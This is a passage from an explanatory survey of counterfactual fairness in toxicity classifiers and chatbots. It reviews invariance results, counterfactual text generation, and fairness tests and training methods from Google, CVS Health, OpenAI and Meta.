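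An invariant predictor must show a particular statistical independence, and Veitch and colleagues found that which one depends on the direction of causation:

- **The text causes the label.** Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, and Z is the review's sentiment. The output of an invariant predictor must be independent of Z, written f(X) ⊥ Z. For a protected attribute, this is demographic parity. The result requires that any non-causal link between Z and the label come from a common cause and not from how the data were selected.
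- **The label causes the text.** A reviewer's star rating for a film shapes what they write, and Z is the film's genre. The output must be independent of Z among reviews with the same rating, written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. For a protected attribute, this is equalized odds.

The two conditions are generally incompatible, so a developer who enforces the wrong one may discard useful information and still not achieve invariance.

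Toxicity labels appear to fit the case where the text causes the label, because raters read a comment before judging it. By the theorem, an invariant classifier should then satisfy demographic parity, yet Garg and colleagues checked equalized odds. Demographic parity is not a safe check either, because the theorem assumes that no common cause links Z to the words Z does not affect, and that assumption can fail. If comments naming gay people also contained more insults of other kinds, a classifier that ignores identity terms would score those comments higher on average. It would violate demographic parity even though swapping the identity term would never change its output.

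A classifier can pass the right statistical test without being invariant. For example, a classifier that flags half of all comments about Muslims and half of all comments about Christians might flag the same sentences whichever group they name. Or it might flag one half of the sentences when they name Muslims and the other half when they name Christians, so that every swap reverses the result. The rates are the same in both cases. Fawkes and Evans proved more generally that, for a yes-or-no classifier whose output varies at all, no set of independences puts any bound on how often the output would stay the same if the attribute changed.

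Here the word swap has a clear advantage over group statistics. It compares the outputs for two versions of the same text, so it would immediately expose the reversing classifier. CTF keeps this feature from the 2017 definition, which compares outcomes for the same individual.

Fawkes and Evans show that when all variables are discrete, as words are, the only invariant functions in almost all causal models are those that use no descendant of the attribute. If a writer's background influenced every word, a classifier that read only the text would almost always have to give every text the same score to meet the full definition.

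### Better counterfactual texts

Several researchers have tried to improve the counterfactuals. In *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2020) tried to remove asymmetric pairs automatically. They used GPT-2, a language model, to estimate how probable each text was, and kept a swapped text only if it was at least as probable as the original. If a hateful post about terrorism names Muslims, most swaps make it less probable, so the filter drops them. The researchers then applied counterfactual logit pairing (CLP) to the remaining pairs.

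*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021), a later version, tested the filter with BERT, a more capable model. On posts from the social network Gab, the F1 score for detecting hate was 73.3 with the filter, the same as without fairness training. Applying CLP to all swaps of non-hateful posts gave 70.0. On neutral template sentences, the filter reduced the difference in logits from 1.99 to 0.87.

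The filter uses probability to decide which pairs should get the same output, but probability is a weak substitute for a judgement about labels. When annotators, who had co-written the paper, chose which of two swaps better preserved a sentence's hatefulness and likelihood, they agreed with GPT-2 63% of the time, against 50% by chance. The filter also works in only one direction. It drops the swap from "Muslim" to "Jew" in a sentence about terrorism, but if the training data contain the version with "Jew", it keeps the swap to "Muslim", and training still pulls the two scores together.

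The test results leave doubt about whether the filter preserved the differences it was meant to protect. In 2020, the researchers expected the CTF gap to stay high on a collection of stereotypical sentences, but it fell from 0.50 to 0.04, as low as on neutral sentences. In 2021, they tested stereotypical sentences from the same source and counted a lower gap as an improvement.

In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) let words other than the identity term change too. They gave LaMDA, a large Google language model, instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". The model turned a comment about headscarves and Muslim women into one about yarmulkes and Jewish men. Three of the researchers then judged whether each rewrite was fluent, avoided references to the original group, had a similar meaning and deserved the same label.

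For comments about Islam, 62.3% of the rewrites passed, compared with 84.5% of word substitutions. On three other topics the methods performed about equally, although the substitution samples were small. Word lists work poorly for phrases such as "transgender athletes", because people rarely write "cisgender athletes" unless they are discussing transgender people.

The rewrites that passed lowered Perspective's toxicity score by 0.15 on average, and the substitutions lowered it by 0.08. These averages cover different sets of comments, but Fryer and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the difference. Perspective may treat all mentions of religion as similarly toxic, and their substitutions could not reveal this because they replaced one religion, Islam, with another, Christianity.

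Rewriting restores part of the prediction step, since words that depend on the identity term can change with it. But no causal model determines which words should change. LaMDA changed "woman" to "man" to fit the yarmulke, although being Jewish does not determine a person's gender, and it replaced "born transgender" with "born left-handed". The judgement that both texts deserve the same label comes from human raters.

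Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, compared plain flips with fuller counterfactuals on two tabular datasets rather than text. One dataset covers children who may have urinary tract infections and the other covers criminal defendants in Florida. For each person, they made one counterfactual by changing only the recorded race and another by prompting a small Llama model to change race along with any features it classed as affected by race.

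They then ran a prediction model on the real and counterfactual records and measured the difference in its activations, the internal values it computes. Activation steering adds a multiple of this difference to the activations during later predictions to weaken the influence of race. The table shows the effects on both datasets at the strength they selected.

| Counterfactuals used to learn the steering | Fall in the average effect of race on predictions | Largest significant loss of accuracy |
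|---|---|---|
| Race flipped, all else unchanged | 0.089 to 0.154 in three of four tests; a rise of 0.165 in the other | 5.5 percentage points |
| Race and dependent features changed by Llama | 0.018 to 0.088 in all four tests | 2.0 percentage points |

Anderson and colleagues suggest that flips create unrealistic records, so that steering also removes some information unrelated to race. They suspect that the one failure occurred because the flips did not change features that correlate with race. They also caution that the two sets of counterfactuals differed in size and filtering, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of counterfactual quality.

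The researchers' method needs no causal model in advance, but it still relies on causal assumptions. Llama's records reflect implicit assumptions about which features race affects. The researchers then discarded 32% of these records in one dataset and 23% in the other because they conflicted with a causal graph, estimated from the data by an algorithm that assumes all relationships are linear and there are no hidden common causes. Llama also had no equations for inferring a person's background variables, so its records are plausible guesses at the counterfactuals that Kusner and colleagues' procedure would compute.

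## Industry tools and chatbot tests

Companies that test for counterfactual fairness have mostly changed only what they can edit directly, such as a word in a comment or the name of a chatbot's user, which avoids having to choose a causal model. The tools from Google, CVS Health, OpenAI and Meta described below all work this way and require no causal graph or equations.

### Counterfactual logit pairing in TensorFlow

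In April 2023, Google added counterfactual logit pairing (CLP) to TensorFlow Model Remediation, an open-source library of training methods for reducing bias. Radharapu (2023) announced the release in *Counterfactual Logit Pairing* and credited the research to a group that included all six people who wrote Garg and colleagues' paper. In its guide to the library, TensorFlow recommends CLP to developers who want "a form of counterfactual fairness" and the library's other method, MinDiff, to those who want equality of opportunity between groups.

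The tutorial in Radharapu's announcement trains a toxicity classifier on the Civil Comments collection. It deletes identity terms rather than swapping them as Garg and colleagues did, so "I'm a gay person" becomes "I'm a person". The developer supplies the list of terms, and training penalises the squared difference between the classifier's outputs for the original comment and the shortened one.

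The tutorial measures success by the flip rate, the share of comments for which deleting the terms changes the classifier's decision. Before CLP, the rate was about 13% for comments about women and 14% for comments about men, compared with 8% overall. Afterwards, the rates for women and men were about 1.3% and 1.4%.

One advantage of deletion over swapping is that two comments that differ only in their identity term become the same text once the term is removed. If deletion changes neither decision, the two comments must have received the same decision. But deleting "he" or "her" often leaves a broken sentence, and Radharapu advises developers of real products to use grammatical counterfactuals instead. The tutorial's list of 50 terms also includes "women" but not "men", and "gay" and "lesbian" but not "straight" or "bisexual", so a comment whose only identity term is "bisexual" has no counterfactual.

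Radharapu left slurs off the list because a comment containing one should get a different toxicity score, and tells developers to work out which other pairs should get different scores. The software manual therefore includes Garg and colleagues' exception for asymmetric counterfactuals. The announcement gives no accuracy or error rates for the retrained classifier, so the tenfold fall does not show how much abuse the classifier still catches.

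The training step takes pairs of examples and does not depend on how they were made. A developer with a causal model could use it to compute counterfactuals and feed them to the same library.

### Google's definition for beginners

Google's *Fairness*, a module in its Machine Learning Crash Course, uses a definition further from the 2017 one. Under this definition, a model is counterfactually fair if two examples "identical in all respects, except a given sensitive attribute" receive the same prediction. In the module's example, 100 people apply to a university, and demographic group is recorded for only six of them. A reviewer finds a majority candidate and a minority candidate with identical qualifications and checks whether the model makes the same decision for both.

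Google's test compares two different people, and Kusner and colleagues had warned against treating such a match as a counterfactual. In the red-car example, the causally fair predictor would fail the test, while the unfair one that uses only the car would pass. Any model that satisfies fairness through unawareness passes this test, as it does the attribute flip.

Google's test is still useful for catching a model that uses group membership directly. Google says the test works when most group data are missing, and that it can reveal unfairness that equal acceptance rates hide, such as a model rejecting the best minority candidate while accepting an equally qualified majority candidate. It also warns that fixing a few pairs may leave unfairness to a whole group in place. Google's module does not mention causal models.

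### Prompts that name no group

LangFair, an open-source Python package from the American health company CVS Health, uses word swaps to test systems that generate text. It replaces words for one race or gender in a developer's own prompts with words for another, then compares the replies using measures of text similarity and sentiment. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, criticise another test, FairPair, for relying on sentiment and word overlap, which cannot distinguish harmless rewording from a change in substance. The same objection applies to LangFair's measures.

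LangFair treats prompts that contain no words for a protected attribute as carrying no risk of counterfactual unfairness. For word swaps, this is true by definition, because a prompt with nothing to replace has no second version whose reply could be compared. A comment without listed terms automatically passes Garg and colleagues' test for the same reason.

Under Kusner and colleagues' definition, LangFair's rule fails whenever the attribute affects the prompt without being named in it. Hofmann and colleagues' prompts never mentioned race, yet models judged the writers of African American English more harshly. If such a writer had belonged to another group, they might have worded the prompt differently and received a different reply. A developer who followed LangFair's rule would never look for this difference.

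Some toolkits for tabular data, such as the R package fairadapt, require the user to supply a causal graph. For each person, fairadapt estimates what the variables downstream of the protected attribute would have been in a reference group, while keeping the person's rank among comparable people the same. This rank has the same role as the background variables in Pearl's procedure. A user could hardly draw such a graph for a chatbot prompt, because it would have to cover every word instead of a dozen table columns.

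### OpenAI's name test

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) tested whether ChatGPT treats users differently depending on their names. They define "first-person fairness" as fairness towards the person using the chatbot, rather than towards someone a system is judging, such as a loan applicant. Alex Beutel also co-wrote Garg and colleagues' paper and helped lead the research behind TensorFlow's CLP release, but the chatbot paper cites neither Garg and colleagues nor Kusner and colleagues.

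When the researchers wrote, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, often because its memory feature had stored it. They took the first message of a real chat and reran it with different stored names, typical of women or men and of Asian, Black, Hispanic or White Americans, changing nothing else. In the model X = T(C, A), the message is C and the name is A. The attribute belongs to the user, as it did to the driver in the insurance example.

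One example is the request "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", where "ece" could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects in 95% of its replies to a user called Anthony, but its replies to a user called Ashley were split almost evenly between the two subjects.

Replies vary by chance, so the researchers had GPT-4o grade many pairs. For each pair, it decided whether giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would represent a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would, or whether neither would. They did not tell it which reply had gone to whom. When they tried telling it, it labelled nearly every difference harmful, and often did so again after they swapped the groups.

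For a prompt x and groups A and B, the harmful-stereotype score is

h(x, A, B) = Pr(the two replies fit the stereotype) − Pr(they fit its reverse),

and the overall score H(A, B) is the average of h over all prompts.

Suppose the grader objects whenever a woman gets education projects and a man gets engineering projects. If p is the chance of an education reply for Ashley and q is the chance for Anthony, the score is p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q, which simplifies to p − q. With q = 0.05 and p at about one half, the score is roughly 0.45. If both names had an even chance of either reply, a quarter of pairs would fit the stereotype and a quarter would fit its reverse, so the score would be zero.

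The score therefore compares two distributions of replies, as Kusner and colleagues' Definition 5 compares two distributions of predictions. It is also more lenient, because it counts only differences that a grader finds harmful. A stereotype on one prompt can cancel a reversed stereotype on another, although Eloundou and colleagues rarely saw negative scores.

"First-Person Fairness in Chatbots" tested six OpenAI models on 66 common tasks. In 100,000 random chats with GPT-4o mini, it found no statistically significant difference in the quality of replies between groups. Gender stereotype scores for that model averaged below 1% in every domain, from employment to travel. Open-ended writing produced the highest scores, especially requests for a story, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the worst scores of the six models. Some differences were too slight for any one user to notice. In GPT-4o's ratings,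 female names got the simpler explanation 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference, though human raters agreed only weakly with its ratings of simple language.

Human raters checked the stereotype grades on public prompts. The table compares their average ratings with GPT-4o's.

| Groups compared | Correlation | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% |
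| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% |

The gender scores are much better supported than the racial ones. Eloundou and colleagues also tried graders from the Llama and Claude families and concluded that none agreed substantially better with people. But Llama 3.1 405B was an exception for Hispanic and White names, where their own figures show a correlation of 0.69, twice that of GPT-4o.

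The researchers acknowledge that people in different groups write differently and ask about different things, and that changing the name cannot detect unfairness that arises from these differences. They are describing, as a limitation, the premise that A does not cause C. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, a summary for general readers, adds that the study focused on English, two genders and common American names, and that not everyone shares their name with a chatbot.

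### The name test in system cards

OpenAI was still using a version of the test in July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that family of models, describes a test in which the user gives a typically male or female name in a greeting and then asks for something, such as a fairytale. GPT-4o grades the replies for harmful gender stereotypes. This version does not compare racial groups.

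The test uses more than 600 prompts that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. OpenAI chose them to be about ten times harder than ordinary traffic, so it divides the score by ten to estimate the difference in normal use. It charts the results for its recent models but does not discuss them.

Both the choice of prompts and the division by ten depend on an old model, GPT-4o mini. A newer model may do well on the prompts that revealed bias in GPT-4o mini but show bias on others, and the test would then make it look fairer than it is.

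OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) does not report the test in its sections on model safety, health, hallucinations, alignment or monitorability. The earlier GPT-5.6 card had a separate section on bias.

### Meta's labels for prompt pairs

Demir, Shen and their colleagues, most of them at Meta, cite both Kusner and colleagues and Garg and colleagues. They try to train a chatbot to give equivalent replies to two versions of a prompt that differ only in the words for the person's group. They write the versions as T(C, a) and T(C, a′), where C is the rest of the prompt. They say C plays the role of the observed features in Kusner and colleagues' 2017 definition, but C stays fixed, while that definition recomputes any feature that the person's group affects.

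Demir and colleagues want the two prompts in a pair to produce roughly the same distribution of advice, assumptions and tone, though not necessarily identical wording. They accept that this goal is sometimes wrong, so they label each of their 2,582 pairs. Each pair compares either Black and White people or women and men.

| Label | Number of pairs | Desired replies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | The same advice in the same tone | Cooking instructions |
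| Dependent | 379 | Different where the group matters | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either approach is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

Dependent pairs are asymmetric counterfactuals in a new setting. Garg and colleagues and Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had used general rules to exclude such pairs from training. The Meta team instead had GPT-5.6 Sol judge each pair individually, using a written policy the team developed with domain experts. Under this policy, a pair is dependent if the group changes what a correct answer contains, for example because it alters a health risk. The agnostic label has no equivalent in counterfactual token fairness, which either compares a pair or leaves it out.

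### Why ordinary training widened the differences

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning against a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences to score replies. Demir and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,000 conversations that mentioned no people, then trained it on the invariant pairs with GRPO, a standard method. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of replies, 16 in this case, and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

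The replies became more helpful, but the differences between groups grew. The model trained in the ordinary way had the largest gap between groups on DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. It also scored lowest on all four of the team's criteria for open-ended replies, which covered substance, tone, assumed ability and unprompted remarks about the person's group.

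The reward model was partly responsible. On average, it scored identical replies 0.243 points higher when the prompt named a White person and 0.236 higher when it named a man. A constant bonus would not affect GRPO, which compares only replies to the same prompt. But the size of the bonus depended on which version of the prompt the reply was written for. Replies written for the White version gained 0.331 points when scored under that version, while replies written for the Black version gained only 0.153. Half the difference between these gains, about 0.09, is a reward for tailoring a reply to the group named in the prompt. The corresponding figure for gender was about 0.15. GRPO can learn from this part of the reward, so it trains the model to answer the two prompts differently.

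Eloundou and colleagues had reported the opposite, that reinforcement learning greatly reduced harmful stereotypes in OpenAI's models. The two results are compatible because Meta's starting model, which was fine-tuned without conversations about people, had little bias for reinforcement learning to remove. Meta's prompts also named the group explicitly, while OpenAI's test supplied only a stored user name. The effect of reinforcement learning probably depends on which responses the reward model scores highly and how biased the chatbot was beforehand.

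### Matching rewards instead of words

The most direct remedy that Demir and colleagues tried resembles CLP. It penalises differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts. This worked well on multiple-choice tests but poorly on longer replies, which began alike and then diverged. Asked about the role of a "male change management executive", one model trained this way described someone who guides an organisation through change. When the prompt said "female" instead, the model added a focus on gender inclusivity.

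Their preferred method compares rewards. Let y be a reply to prompt x and y′ a reply to its counterpart x′, and let r be the score from the reward model. A simple rule-based program, τ, swaps the group words in a reply, turning "he" into "she" and so on, but leaves phrases such as "Black Friday" alone. Training then reduces

½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])².

If x names a woman, the first term compares the average score of the replies written for her with the average score that the replies written for the man would get if addressed to her. Both averages use her prompt, so any general bonus for that prompt cancels out. The second term makes the same comparison using the man's prompt.

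The model trained this way scored highest for open-ended replies and was about as helpful as the others on prompts that mentioned no one. In a separate run, the team mixed all kinds of prompts except agnostic pairs and applied the matching only to invariant pairs. Replies to dependent pairs kept their quality, whereas under ordinary training their quality fell. But on a multiple-choice test, the model correctly answered fewer of the questions that called for different treatment, and its DiscrimEval gap ended as large as under ordinary training.

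The methods only slowed the growth of bias, and every trained model was less even-handed than the unhelpful one it started from. The scores for open-ended replies are also uncertain. Three language models assigned them, each given one reply at a time and estimating how it would judge the same prompt with the group changed. Their agreement on invariant pairs, corrected for chance, was only 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

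Equal average rewards do not guarantee equivalent replies either. If a chatbot gave Ashley education projects and Anthony engineering projects, and the reward model rated both sets equally good for either user, the penalty would be zero. OpenAI's test compares the replies themselves, so it could still flag the pair.

Demir and colleagues say the labels rest on "contestable normative claims" about when a person's group should affect a reply. They plan to publish the prompt pairs but not the scoring rubrics. A developer who adopts their method doesn't need a causal model but must decide for every pair of prompts whether the replies should match.
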